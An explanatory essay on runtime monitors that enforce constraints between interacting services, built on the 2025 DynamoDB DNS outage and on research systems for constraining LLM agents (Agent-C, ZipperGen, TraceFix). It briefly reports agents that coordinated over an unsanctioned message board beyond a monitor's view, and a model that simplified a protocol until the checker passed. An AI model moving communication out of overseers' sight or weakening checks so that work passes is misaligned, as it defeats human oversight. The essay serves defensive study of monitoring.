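# AI monitors that enforce constraints between interacting services, and the risks of relying on them

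## Interacting services, the constraints between them, and what a monitor does

Most large computer systems consist of many separate programs, called services, that call one another over a network and can change state they share. An online shop might run one service for payments and another for the stock count. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a command line or a cloud account, also counts as a service because its actions change things that other programs depend on.

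Shared state is anything that more than one service reads or writes, such as a database entry or a configuration file. Each service follows its own rules, which its developers can test by running it alone. A coordination constraint, by contrast, is a rule about the combined actions of several services, such as "never send out an order that another service has refunded" or "never delete the configuration that is in use". A service may break a coordination constraint while doing exactly what its developers intended, because whether an action is allowed can depend on information that another service holds and that can change while the work is under way.

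A monitor is a component that observes other components, assesses whether they have broken or will break a constraint, and reports or intervenes. Some monitors follow fixed rules, and others rely partly on a trained model. The purpose of both kinds is easiest to see in a case where nothing enforced a constraint.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs for its customers and for many of its own systems. To connect to it, a program looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates the name into a numeric IP address. If DNS returns no address, the program cannot connect, even if the database is working. Each regional name covers hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over the servers. Because their number and capacity change constantly, AWS uses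 automation to manage the DNS records.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. The DNS Planner tracks the health and capacity of the load balancers and periodically issues a plan that lists the load balancers for each DNS name and the share of traffic each should receive. The DNS Enactor applies the plan by changing records in Route 53, the AWS service that stores DNS records and answers queries. Three Enactors run independently at separate sites, so updates continue if one site fails.

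Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later gave a more detailed account at the company's re:Invent conference. The wording comes from an automatically generated transcript, which Kazuya published as *AWS re:Invent 2025*, but *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a Surfing Complexity blog post on the same talk, describes the same mechanisms. Howard explained that the Enactors take turns by means of a lock, a marker that gives its holder the sole right to make changes. Each endpoint, meaning each DNS name the system manages, has its own lock. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again.

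He also explained that an Enactor puts each plan into effect by building a complete new set of records and then redirecting a pointer so that the public name leads to the new set. Old sets accumulate, and a clean-up process deletes those from plans much older than the latest.

Combining the two accounts gives the following sequence. Howard made up the plan numbers for illustration, and the letters are added for clarity.

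1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks, once, that it is newer than the plan applied before it. The check passes.
2. Enactor A tries to take a lock, fails, waits and tries again, several times in a row. The Planner meanwhile issues many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applies plan 145 to all endpoints without delay and starts the clean-up, which looks for plans far older than 145.
4. Enactor A finally obtains the lock for the main regional endpoint and installs plan 110 over the newer plan. Its check is long out of date, and it does not repeat it.
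5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age. Plan 110 is now the plan in use, so the regional name leads nowhere.

The written summary describes only two Enactors and attributes the problem to "unusually high delays". Howard conceded that this wording was too ambiguous. The team saw one Enactor repeatedly lose the contest for the lock, when they would have expected all three to lose equally often, and each wait put it further behind. In his version, the third Enactor is busy installing plan 146 at the critical moment, but this does not affect the outcome. The accounts differ somewhat on what went wrong in step 4. AWS's summary presents the stale check as a safeguard that failed. According to Howard, the team had considered the possibility of an older plan replacing a newer one and thought it tolerable, since the next update would correct it. They had not imagined a plan so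 old that the clean-up would delete it immediately.

The regional name stopped returning addresses at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 (6:48 UTC on 20 October, the date the talk uses). Engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m., as outdated answers expired from DNS caches. Other AWS services that depend on DynamoDB took far longer to recover, partly because load-balancer health checks began to fail on healthy machines, and AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* noted that some customers reported trouble for up to 15 hours.

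The Enactors were still running and newer plans were available, so the empty record could have been replaced sooner, but a safety feature kept it empty for nearly three hours. With every update, an Enactor also writes a rollback record that points to the plan in use just before, so that an operator can return to it quickly. The two changes form one transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. The previous plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing, so every update failed until people intervened.

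Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this second defect is the real bug and that the race merely exposed it, since an operator who deleted the same record by hand would also have halted all the Enactors. This convincingly explains how long the outage lasted, but it doesn't make the constraint less important. In both cases the outage starts with the deletion of a plan in use, and a check in front of Route 53, rather than inside the Enactor's own code, would have covered the manual deletion too.

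The race did not involve AI. The Planner and the Enactors are conventional automation, and engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, only afterwards, to read logs and help build a mathematical model of the system. The Financial Times attributed a separate, small interruption in December 2025 to an AI tool, while Amazon attributed it to misconfigured access controls. The outage is a good starting point because the missing check is easy to state: before a plan is deleted, the system confirms that no endpoint is using it.

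### Why checks before deployment did not catch it

Nearly every part of this system existed to make it more reliable. Surfing Complexity says that the redundant Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record each look like a good design decision. The clean-up, for example, kept Route 53 from filling up with old records. The outage came from how these parts interacted under unusual timing.

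Two outside engineers have reproduced the race with model checkers, tools that work through every possible order of steps in a simplified description of a system. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, reproduced it with one Planner, two Enactors and four plans: the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, the slower one then installs plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3, which is now active. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on that work and shows that the violation occurs when receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up are three separate steps, between which another Enactor can act, but cannot occur when they form a single indivisible step. The post classifies the flaw as one of time of check against time of update, in which a fact is true when a program checks it but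 false by the time the program acts on it.

Both models rest on AWS's public description and on simplifying assumptions, as Younas points out, so they reproduce the logic of the race but cannot confirm the details of the code. AWS, which had access to the code, built its own model after the outage and found that the original design did not contain the race. Small later changes to the implementation had introduced it. A formal proof at the design stage would therefore not have revealed the race, and ordinary testing offered little help either. Howard remarked that one might run a unit test over this code a million times and never see the order of events that caused the failure.

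The violation was visible in the running system when neither the design documents nor the test results showed it. This is the main argument for checking a system while it runs, but it does not show that a monitor would have been easy to build or would have worked.

### The four steps of a monitor

Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), contrasts it with model checking. A model checker examines all the runs that a model allows, whereas a monitor follows the one run actually taking place and gives a verdict based on the events so far. A monitor works in four steps: it observes, estimates the state, judges and acts. A hypothetical monitor for the DynamoDB records illustrates these steps.

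The monitor needs to read a trace, which is a recorded sequence of events. Here the trace would have to contain every request from every Enactor to redirect a pointer or delete a plan. A monitor attached only to Enactor B would detect plan 145 being applied and the clean-up starting, but it would miss Enactor A putting plan 110 back. Bollig treats this kind of partial observation as normal for monitors.

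The monitor then builds a state estimate from the trace, inferring the current condition of the system. Here the estimate covers only which plan each endpoint is using, but it must be up to date. If it still shows plan 145 in use a moment after Enactor A has installed plan 110, deleting plan 110 will look harmless.

Judging means comparing the proposed action and the state estimate with the constraint. Bollig allows for three verdicts: the property holds, it fails, or it is too early to tell. A single event can show that the system has broken a prohibition such as "never delete the plan in use", but compliance so far usually can't show that the prohibition holds, because the system may still break it later.

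Monitors differ most in the last step, which is to act. Some only report, like the alarms at AWS. Howard said that hundreds went off for his team alone, and that it took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed straight at the cause. Such alarms can shorten an outage, but they come after the commit, when an action takes effect on shared state. Other monitors intervene before the commit. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) calls this runtime enforcement and demonstrates it on a simulated cruise control whose faulty controller would bring a car within 10 metres of the one ahead. The enforcer sits between the controller and the car. It delays one command to accelerate, suppresses another, and inserts a command to slow down.

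Suppression would have been enough for the DNS records. If a monitor had blocked the deletion of plan 110, the endpoint would have kept working with an outdated distribution of traffic until the next update, which the team had considered tolerable.

A monitor that checks which plan is in use, approves a deletion and lets it proceed a moment later is still unsafe, because Enactor A could install the old plan between the check and the deletion. This would repeat the flaw the monitor was meant to guard against. To be safe, the check and the deletion have to commit together. Route 53 accepts batches of changes that fail as a whole if any one of them fails, and the Enactors already relied on this for their lock. In principle, a deletion could include a condition about the plan in use in the same way.

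### Rule-based and learned monitors, and their two errors

The monitor just described is rule-based, meaning that fixed logic computes its verdict from the action and the recorded state. Here the logic compares two plan identifiers. An engineer can read it, and it always gives the same answer for the same input. Its weakness is that someone must have anticipated the constraint and written it correctly, and writing it correctly is harder when the rule concerns something less clearly defined than an identifier. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, describes gates made of hand-written code that inspect an agent's output, and concludes that the monitor itself then needs measuring.

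A learned monitor uses a trained model to reach its verdict. One type, the anomaly detector, learns from past traces what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. Such a detector might have flagged Enactor A's long run of failed attempts to take the lock, although nobody had written a rule about it. But repeatedly failing to take the lock breaks no constraint, and the detector would have had no way to determine that this delay was about to matter. Another type is a language model that reads a proposed action and its context. It can apply an instruction such as "do not delete anything a customer still needs", for which no simple comparison exists. With a learned monitor, however, one can't read the logic to find out how it will decide a new case.

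Either type of monitor can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a violation that the monitor lets through, and the miss rate is the share of violations it misses. A false block is a permitted action that the monitor stops, and the false block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops. Because the two rates have different denominators, a monitor with a low false block rate can still stop far more permitted actions than violations when violations are rare. Suppose services attempt a million actions, ten of which would break a constraint, and a monitor has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false block rate of 0.1 per cent. It stops nine of the ten violations and about a thousand permitted actions, so fewer than one in a hundred of its blocks is correct.

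Whether that is acceptable depends on which actions were blocked. If the monitor wrongly stops a clean-up, some old records stay in Route 53 longer than necessary, and there is room for many of them. But the same automation also moves traffic away from a failing site, and Howard stressed that these updates have to go through quickly. Wrongly blocking one of them could prolong an outage.

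## How a constraint is written so that a monitor can check it

An engineer understands the rule "never delete the plan in use", but before a program can test it, someone has to decide which recorded events matter, what "in use" means and when the rule applies. For the DynamoDB records, the action apply(e, p) points endpoint e to plan p, and delete(p) removes the records of plan p. Every plan has a generation number, gen(p), and later plans have higher numbers. Each step t is the commit of one action, and active(e, t) is the plan that endpoint e is using immediately before step t.

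Either of two rules would have interrupted the sequence that led to the outage:

- Newer-plan rule: if step t is apply(e, p), then gen(p) > gen(active(e, t)).
- Deletion rule: if step t is delete(p), then active(e, t) ≠ p for every endpoint e.

A monitor also needs rules for how actions change the state. After apply(e, p), the active plan of e is p, and every other action leaves it unchanged.

The formulas specify details that the English sentence leaves open. Both refer to the state at commit, so the comparison Enactor A made when it picked up its plan is irrelevant. The deletion rule covers all endpoints, including one that still uses an old plan after the others have switched to a newer one.

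The newer-plan rule, however, is too strict. An operator who uses the rollback record is deliberately replacing a newer plan with an older one, and a monitor that enforced the formula as written would block the operator in the middle of an emergency. Whoever writes the rule has to anticipate deliberate rollbacks and add an exception for them.

### The deletion rule as a state machine

Schneider introduced the security automaton, a kind of state machine for expressing constraints, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). It reads a run one action at a time and moves from state to state. If the current state has no transition for the next action, the automaton rejects the run. His simplest example prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. This automaton has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

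The deletion rule has the same shape. For plan 110 and the main regional endpoint, the machine looks like this:

| Current state | Apply plan 110 | Apply another plan | Delete plan 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 110 not active | go to "active" | stay | stay |
| Plan 110 active | stay | go to "not active" | no transition: reject |

The machine starts in "not active". Running the outage through it takes three steps:

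| Committed action | Newer-plan rule | Deletion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enactor B applies plan 145 | satisfied | stays in "not active" |
| Enactor A applies plan 110 | broken, since 110 < 145 | goes to "active" |
| Enactor B deletes plan 110 | does not apply | no transition: reject |

The lock attempts, the delays and the outdated check do not appear, because neither rule depends on them. The monitor can check both rules without information about why Enactor A was late.

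A full monitor would need one such machine for every pair of plan and endpoint, which would be impractical to draw. Schneider therefore also gives a notation in which variables hold the state and each rule has a condition and an update. Here, one variable per endpoint is enough, holding the identifier of its active plan. He also shows that several monitors of this kind running together enforce all their rules, so engineers can write and test the deletion rule separately from the newer-plan rule.

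### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can enforce

The deletion rule is a safety property in the narrow sense used in computer science, which means it requires that some bad thing never happens. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker define both exactly in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They treat an execution as a finite or infinite sequence of actions, and a property P as a test that each execution passes or fails regardless of other executions.

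- P is a safety property if every execution that fails P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, so that every execution with the same beginning also fails.
- P is a liveness property if every finite execution has at least one continuation that passes P.

Once an Enactor has deleted the active plan, nothing that happens later can make the run compliant again. By contrast, the requirement that an endpoint without a working record eventually gets one is a liveness property. The regional name returned no addresses for nearly three hours, but the system never violated this requirement during that time, because a repair could still follow, and eventually one did.

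Adding a time limit can turn a requirement into a safety property. "No endpoint goes without a working record for more than five minutes" is a safety property, and the system would have broken it at 11:53 p.m. Schneider likewise classifies a maximum waiting time for a shared resource as a safety property, but not a promise that nobody waits forever. This is a good reason for people writing monitor rules to replace "eventually" with a specific time limit.

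Schneider's main result is a proof that a monitor whose only power is to stop a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor reads the actions of one run as they occur and has no information about what the program would do next. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many actions. It also cannot allow an unacceptable sequence, even if later actions might correct it, because the program might end there.

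A monitor cannot enforce a liveness property, such as the requirement that an endpoint eventually receive its record. While the record is missing, it may still arrive, so the monitor has no definite violation to act on. Stopping the run would only ensure that the record never arrives. Schneider notes that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. With a five-minute deadline, for example, a monitor can report that the time has passed but cannot prevent it from passing.

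Ligatti and colleagues compare two kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only stop the run, while an edit automaton can also suppress actions that a program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. They hold both to two standards. Soundness means that the output always obeys the property, and transparency means that a run that already obeys the property keeps its meaning. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked every action would count as enforcing the deletion rule perfectly.

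One of Schneider's sample policies, for electronic commerce, prohibits any run in which a customer pays for a service that the seller doesn't provide. A run that includes a payment therefore violates the policy until the seller delivers. A truncation automaton must either stop the run at the payment, which also blocks honest sales, or let the payment through without being able to make the seller deliver. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the seller attempts delivery and then release both. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce strictly more than the safety properties, including some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

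Schneider saw no material difference between replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one and stopping the run. The extra power comes from holding an action and releasing it later, but this has practical limits that the proof does not cover. The model treats the program's attempted actions as a given sequence, whereas a real seller may wait for the money before delivering. Holding the payment then prevents the delivery that would release it. An inserted action also has to succeed. During the DynamoDB outage, a monitor could have detected the empty record and inserted an update, but the update would have failed like all the others if it had used the Enactors' own transaction.

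### Agent-C: checking tool calls as a model writes them

The rules so far concern programs whose possible actions engineers know in advance. An AI agent chooses its actions while it runs, but it acts through a fixed list of tools, and each tool call has a name and arguments that a formula can refer to. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to apply formal rules to language-model agents. Its system, Agent-C, has a small rule language with predicates such as Before, After, Forall and Exists.

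One example from Agent-C is a simulated customer-service desk, where the agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. The rule allows a call to the tool that fetches order details only if the agent has already called the tool that looks up a user by email, the lookup succeeded, the order exists, and that user owns it. The last two conditions depend on the shop's database, not on the history of calls, so the tool developers supply read-only functions that fetch those facts.

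Agent-C then checks each call in the following order:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that the arguments are complete and of the right type.
2. Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules for this tool require.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules.
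5. If one could, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Step 4 applies the definition of a safety property. Agent-C rejects a call if making it would violate the constraint in a way that no later step could repair. With open-weight models, whose token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can return to the start of the rejected call and continue from there, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt.

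The limit that Schneider identified applies to After rules, such as a requirement that an agent close any file it opens. The agent can still comply while the session continues, so the solver has no violation to reject. Agent-C makes the rule checkable by adding an end marker to the trace when the agent tries to finish. If the file is still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error status. It does not insert the missing close call, so it detects violations of After rules but does not prevent them.

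Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B followed the retail policy in 37.7 per cent of tasks without Agent-C and in all of them with it. The share of tasks it completed within the policy rose from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent. On the same tasks, Agent-C raised the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 93.0 to 100 per cent and its completion rate from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent. The difference was larger on 17 retail tasks in which the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the policy. Agent-C raised Sonnet 4.5's compliance on these tasks from 23.5 to 100 per cent and reduced the share in which it carried out the harmful request from 29.4 per cent to zero.

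The safety checks did not reduce usefulness in these tests, but they increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. In one airline setting, AgentSpec, another rule-based framework, completed slightly more tasks. The perfect compliance scores are not very surprising, since a call that the solver rejects never runs, but they indicate that the implementation works as designed. The harm scores are stronger independent evidence because the researchers listed the harmful action sequences by hand, though they come from only 17 hostile scenarios in each domain.

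Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' state, and for interacting services this assumption matters more than any of the scores. If another service can change an order's owner between the check and the call, Agent-C's approval may be out of date by the time the call takes effect, just as Enactor A's was. The published design therefore suits one agent working alone with its tools. To enforce a coordination constraint, the tool would have to repeat the state check as part of the commit.

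### Message sequence charts: deriving each program from one description

When several agents exchange messages, engineers can avoid some violations by writing a single description of the whole exchange instead of a separate program for each agent. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) does this with message sequence charts, a standard type of diagram in communications engineering that has a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. The paper turns these charts into a programming language and presents a Python implementation, ZipperGen.

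In one example, a Planner drafts a plan and decides whether a human Reviewer should look at it. An Executor carries out the plan, and an Orchestrator combines the result with any critique. The global program specifies who sends what to whom and which participant owns each decision. ZipperGen then derives a local program for each participant by keeping only the steps that involve that participant, a process called projection.

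Projection must also add messages that the designer didn't write. Suppose A tosses a coin repeatedly and B has to perform one step for each round until A gets tails. B can't know when to stop unless A tells it. ZipperGen therefore makes the owner of each decision send the outcome to every participant whose next steps may depend on it. In the review example, the Orchestrator learns from such a message whether to expect a critique before the result.

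The main theorem is that the projected programs have the same complete runs as the global description, ignoring the added messages. The programs are also proven to be free of deadlock, meaning that every partial run can continue to completion. The proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs line by line. If the global description places an external action after a human approval, the programs preserve that order. Violations of such ordering rules are impossible by construction, so a monitor does not need to block them.

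The guarantee covers only messages, not what happens inside a model call, tool call or human decision. It assumes that each of these returns a value of the right type and that loops end. It also applies only to participants whose programs come from the global description. A DNS system built this way could route every installation and deletion of a plan through one participant, which would do them in a safe order, but an operator deleting a record by hand would still bypass it. The design would also lose some of the independence that AWS seeks by running three Enactors.

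### TraceFix: a verified protocol and a partial monitor

In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the coordination protocol and a model checker checks it for mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description and lists the agents, the locks they share, the channels between them, and the message labels each channel may carry. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that translates into the specification language TLA+. The TLA+ model checker tests the protocol within set limits, such as at most three waiting messages per channel. If it finds a deadlock or another violation, it outputs the exact sequence of steps that led to it, and Claude uses this counterexample to repair the protocol.

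All 48 test tasks passed, 30 at the first attempt and the other 18 after at most four repairs. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In one typical case, a coordinating agent stopped after it had processed the expected number of messages. Another agent's tool call then failed, and that agent sent a further message that no agent would receive. Like the DynamoDB race, this happens only under unusual timing.

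At run time, each agent receives its verified steps as part of its prompt, and a monitor checks every coordination action. The monitor rejects messages that use an undeclared channel or label, and requests for locks that the protocol doesn't list. It doesn't check the order of steps, so keeping to that order depends on each agent following its prompt. For example, if the protocol has every agent take lock X before lock Y, but one agent takes Y first while another holds X, each request is valid by itself, and the two agents can end up waiting for each other forever.

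Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others, using GPT-5 mini for the agents and 432 runs for each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, without channel and lock rules | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
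| Shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. The monitor more than halved the share of stuck runs compared with the prompt alone, and the researchers attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps out of order. They suggest recording each agent's position in its protocol so that the monitor could check the order too. The mediator had the fewest stuck runs, but its strictness left it unable to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, and more than half of its runs left some objective unmet.

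A separate comparison kept the monitor and changed only the protocol. On 15 tasks, 14.1 per cent of runs got stuck with protocols that had passed the model checker, against 31.1 per cent with unverified ones. So a good part of the benefit came from having a better protocol to enforce. Even a verified protocol does not guarantee that the work finishes, because the checker tests only safety properties. Xia and colleagues deliberately left out liveness because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times, and a rule that every run must end would exclude valid protocols.

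### When the written rule is not the intended one

Each of these systems enforces the constraint that a person or model wrote, even if the formula doesn't match the intention. The newer-plan rule, for example, would block every legitimate rollback.

Most organisations write their policies in prose, which a language model can be asked to translate into rules that a monitor can check. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C rules. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones, mostly by adding redundant checks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, both sets of rules produced 100 per cent compliance and 42.1 per cent task completion on the ordinary retail tasks. This is encouraging, but it covers only one translating model and one policy, so it doesn't establish a general error rate for translation. The researchers also didn't report testing the generated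 rules against hostile customers. Without such a test, an omitted condition could go unnoticed, because it affects the score only if some task depends on it, and ordinary customers rarely try to send a refund to the wrong account.

A small experiment by Bollig and colleagues measured how often a formally valid text has the wrong meaning. Language models had to write ZipperGen workflows for an arithmetic expression and make the whole result 0 if a division by zero occurred. GPT-4.1's workflows passed every static check in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. The other four replaced just the division with 0 and returned −10. Across the three models that produced any valid workflows, 28 workflows passed the checks and 22 of those were correct. Although the error rate doesn't carry over to company policies, because the task was arithmetic and the sample was small, the type of error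 does, because the faulty workflows applied an exception to too little of the expression and policies contain many exceptions.

Repairing a formal text can also move it away from its purpose. When the model checker in TraceFix ran out of time on a complicated protocol, the language model sometimes simplified the branches and retries until the check finished. The proof then applied to the simplified protocol, which lacked some of the behaviour the task required. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that nobody should accept specifications written by language models at face value, and that monitors should still be built and constraints enforced by formal methods. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no measurements, but the ZipperGen and TraceFix results support its caution.

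Engineers can catch some of these errors by testing a proposed rule on traces that they already know should pass or fail. The outage trace correctly fails the deletion rule. The newer-plan rule wrongly rejects a trace of an operator's rollback, so engineers learn before the monitor goes into service that the rule is missing an exception. This method works only for situations that someone has recorded or imagined.

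A monitor cannot check some constraints, however carefully people write them. Schneider discusses one example, information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, which a monitor cannot determine from a single run. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after a program has read a secret file, though this also blocks harmless messages. A learned monitor has only the same single run to work from, so it can estimate whether a leak is likely but cannot establish whether one occurred.

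More often the logic is simple but one of the facts is hard to check. "Do not delete anything a customer still needs" has the same form as the deletion rule, but no database field records what a customer needs. An engineer could substitute "anything a customer has opened in the past 90 days". The monitor would then allow the deletion of tax records that a customer opens once a year, and block the deletion of files that a customer opened yesterday only to confirm that they were no longer needed.

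Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent acts. To make this checkable, Agent-C adds a tool that records the confirmation in the trace, so the solver can verify that the agent called the tool before making a change. But the supervised agent still has to interpret the customer's message and decide whether it means yes. If the agent misreads a hesitant reply as consent, the trace will show a confirmation and the check will pass.

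A separate learned model could read the conversation and determine whether the customer agreed, while fixed logic continues to check the order of calls and the state of the database. The rule stays readable, but its result is then only as reliable as the model's answer.

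## How a monitor keeps track of the system's state

To apply the deletion rule, a monitor has to track which plan each endpoint is using. Unless it runs inside the database that holds the records, it has to infer the plan from a trace. Events reach the trace late and sometimes in the wrong order, and the monitoring software can lose some of them.

### What a monitor can observe

A monitor placed in front of Route 53 receives requests before they take effect, but most other evidence arrives afterwards. Logs are lines of text that a program writes about its own work, and they contain only what its developers chose to record. Metrics are numbers, such as the error rate over the past minute. They are easy to collect, but a count of deletions does not show which plans were deleted. Messages between services show what one program sent to another, but not what the recipient did with it.

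Each piece of evidence describes one part of the system at one moment, and a monitor cannot simply add the pieces together. *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems* (Babaoğlu and Marzullo, 1993) explains that a state assembled from remote reports may be obsolete, incomplete or inconsistent. An inconsistent state is one that even an ideal observer outside the system could never have seen.

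Their example is a monitor that looks for deadlock among three services. Each service that sends a request waits for the reply before it continues, and the monitor asks each service whose requests it has not yet answered. Events could unfold like this:

1. Service 1 reports that it owes service 2 a reply.
2. Service 1 sends that reply, and then sends a request of its own to service 3.
3. Service 2 reports that it owes service 3 a reply.
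4. Service 3 reports that it owes service 1 a reply.

According to the three reports, service 2 is waiting for service 1, service 1 for service 3, and service 3 for service 2. The monitor therefore announces a deadlock, but there never was one, because service 1 had answered service 2 before starting to wait for service 3. Each report was true when its sender made it. The error comes from combining an early report from service 1 with a later one from service 3, which already reflects a request that service 1 had not yet sent when it reported. Babaoğlu and Marzullo point out that querying the services more often gives the monitor a more recent view of the system but does not guarantee a consistent one.

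### Causal order and vector clocks

Clocks on different machines never agree exactly, so timestamps cannot always settle which of two events came first. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed that the relation "happened before" gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events unordered. Schwarz and Mattern, in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, prefer to call this relation causality, because it captures which events could have influenced which others. Event e causally precedes event f in any of these cases:

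- e and f occur in the same service, and e occurs first.
- e is the sending of a message, and f is the receipt of that message.
- A chain of such steps leads from e to f.

If neither event precedes the other, the two are concurrent. Neither could have influenced the other, whatever a wall clock would have shown.

A vector clock lets a program compute this order. Each service keeps a list of counters, one for every service, all starting at zero. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. A service that receives a message adds one to its own counter and then, for each position, keeps the larger of its own value and the message's. Event e causally precedes event f exactly when no counter of e is larger than the corresponding counter of f and the two lists differ.

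Suppose an online shop has three services, Payments, Warehouse and Support, and must never ship a refunded order. Payments refunds an order and sends a notice to Support, which receives it. Meanwhile, Warehouse ships the same order. Two monitors receive reports of all four events over different network routes.

| Event | Clock (Payments, Warehouse, Support) | Arrival at monitor 1 | Arrival at monitor 2 |
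|---|---|---|---|
| Payments refunds the order | (1, 0, 0) | first | third |
| Payments sends a notice to Support | (2, 0, 0) | second | fourth |
| Support receives the notice | (2, 0, 1) | third | second |
| Warehouse sends the order out | (0, 1, 0) | fourth | first |

If the monitors order events by arrival, monitor 1 reports a violation because the refund reached it before the dispatch, and monitor 2 reports none. Babaoğlu and Marzullo warn that separate observers can react in conflicting ways like this even when each has built a consistent state.

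The clocks show that the refund, (1, 0, 0), and the dispatch, (0, 1, 0), are concurrent. Warehouse had not received notice of the refund when it dispatched the order. If Support had passed the notice on and Warehouse had received it before the dispatch, the dispatch would have carried the clock (2, 2, 2), and both monitors could have established that Warehouse dispatched the order after receiving the notice. Monitors can also use the clocks to detect missing events. When monitor 2 receives Support's event with the clock (2, 0, 1), the first counter shows that two Payments events are still missing, so the monitor can wait for them before giving a verdict.

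Even if the causal order shows that the two events were concurrent and neither service ignored any information, the customer may still end up with both the money and the goods. Engineers can make the monitors agree by using atomic broadcast, a kind of protocol that delivers all messages to every recipient in the same order. The monitors then reach the same verdict, but the agreed order may differ from the order in which the events took place, and the parcel may already have left. To prevent the violation, Payments and Warehouse would have to commit their actions through something they share, such as a single status record for the customer's order.

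Vector clocks also order events across services using only the messages that carry their timestamps. If two events are linked only through a channel the monitor doesn't read, they look concurrent even if one led directly to the other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that coordinated over an unsanctioned message board, which is the kind of channel a monitor might not read.

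### Rules about what an agent could have known

When information takes time to travel, a rule can require an agent to act correctly on the information it has received. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) develops a language for such rules and adds it to ZipperGen, a framework that derives each agent's program from one global description.

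In his main example, one agent, the TestRunner, runs tests on a proposed change to some code. A Security agent scans the change for vulnerabilities, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. Both reviewers can send updates after their first report. The Committer may merge only if the tests have passed with no later failure, the scan has cleared the code with no later critical finding, and both results concern the version now up for merging. The part of the rule about test results reads:

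@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The operator @TestRunner moves the evaluation to the latest TestRunner event in the Committer's causal past. The S stands for "since" and requires that the tests passed at some point and that no later TestRunner event has had the status "failed" or "pending". The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts on a new version, so an old pass cannot count for new code. The Committer also compares @TestRunner.candidate, the version the TestRunner was working on, with the version in the merge proposal. If no TestRunner event has reached the Committer, the comparison counts as false and the merge stays blocked.

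Suppose the tests pass and the Committer receives the result. Another test then fails, but the message about it is still in transit when the Committer decides whether to merge. The formula is true, so the Committer merges. As Bollig notes, a monitor that kept one log of all events, ordered by sending time, would count the failure and block the merge.

So that agents can evaluate such formulas locally, every message carries a vector clock and the latest known values of the formulas and variables that the rules use. A recipient copies the values for another agent only if the message contains more recent information about that agent, so messages that arrive out of order don't replace newer values with older ones. Bollig proves that the value computed this way always equals the value that the logic defines for that event, and he checked the proof in Lean. This merge rule added about 0.05 to 0.07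 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send the data, and 1.2 kilobytes per message. With a test formula of 16 conditions, the extra data grew from 1.1 kilobytes per message for two agents to 17 kilobytes for 32 agents.

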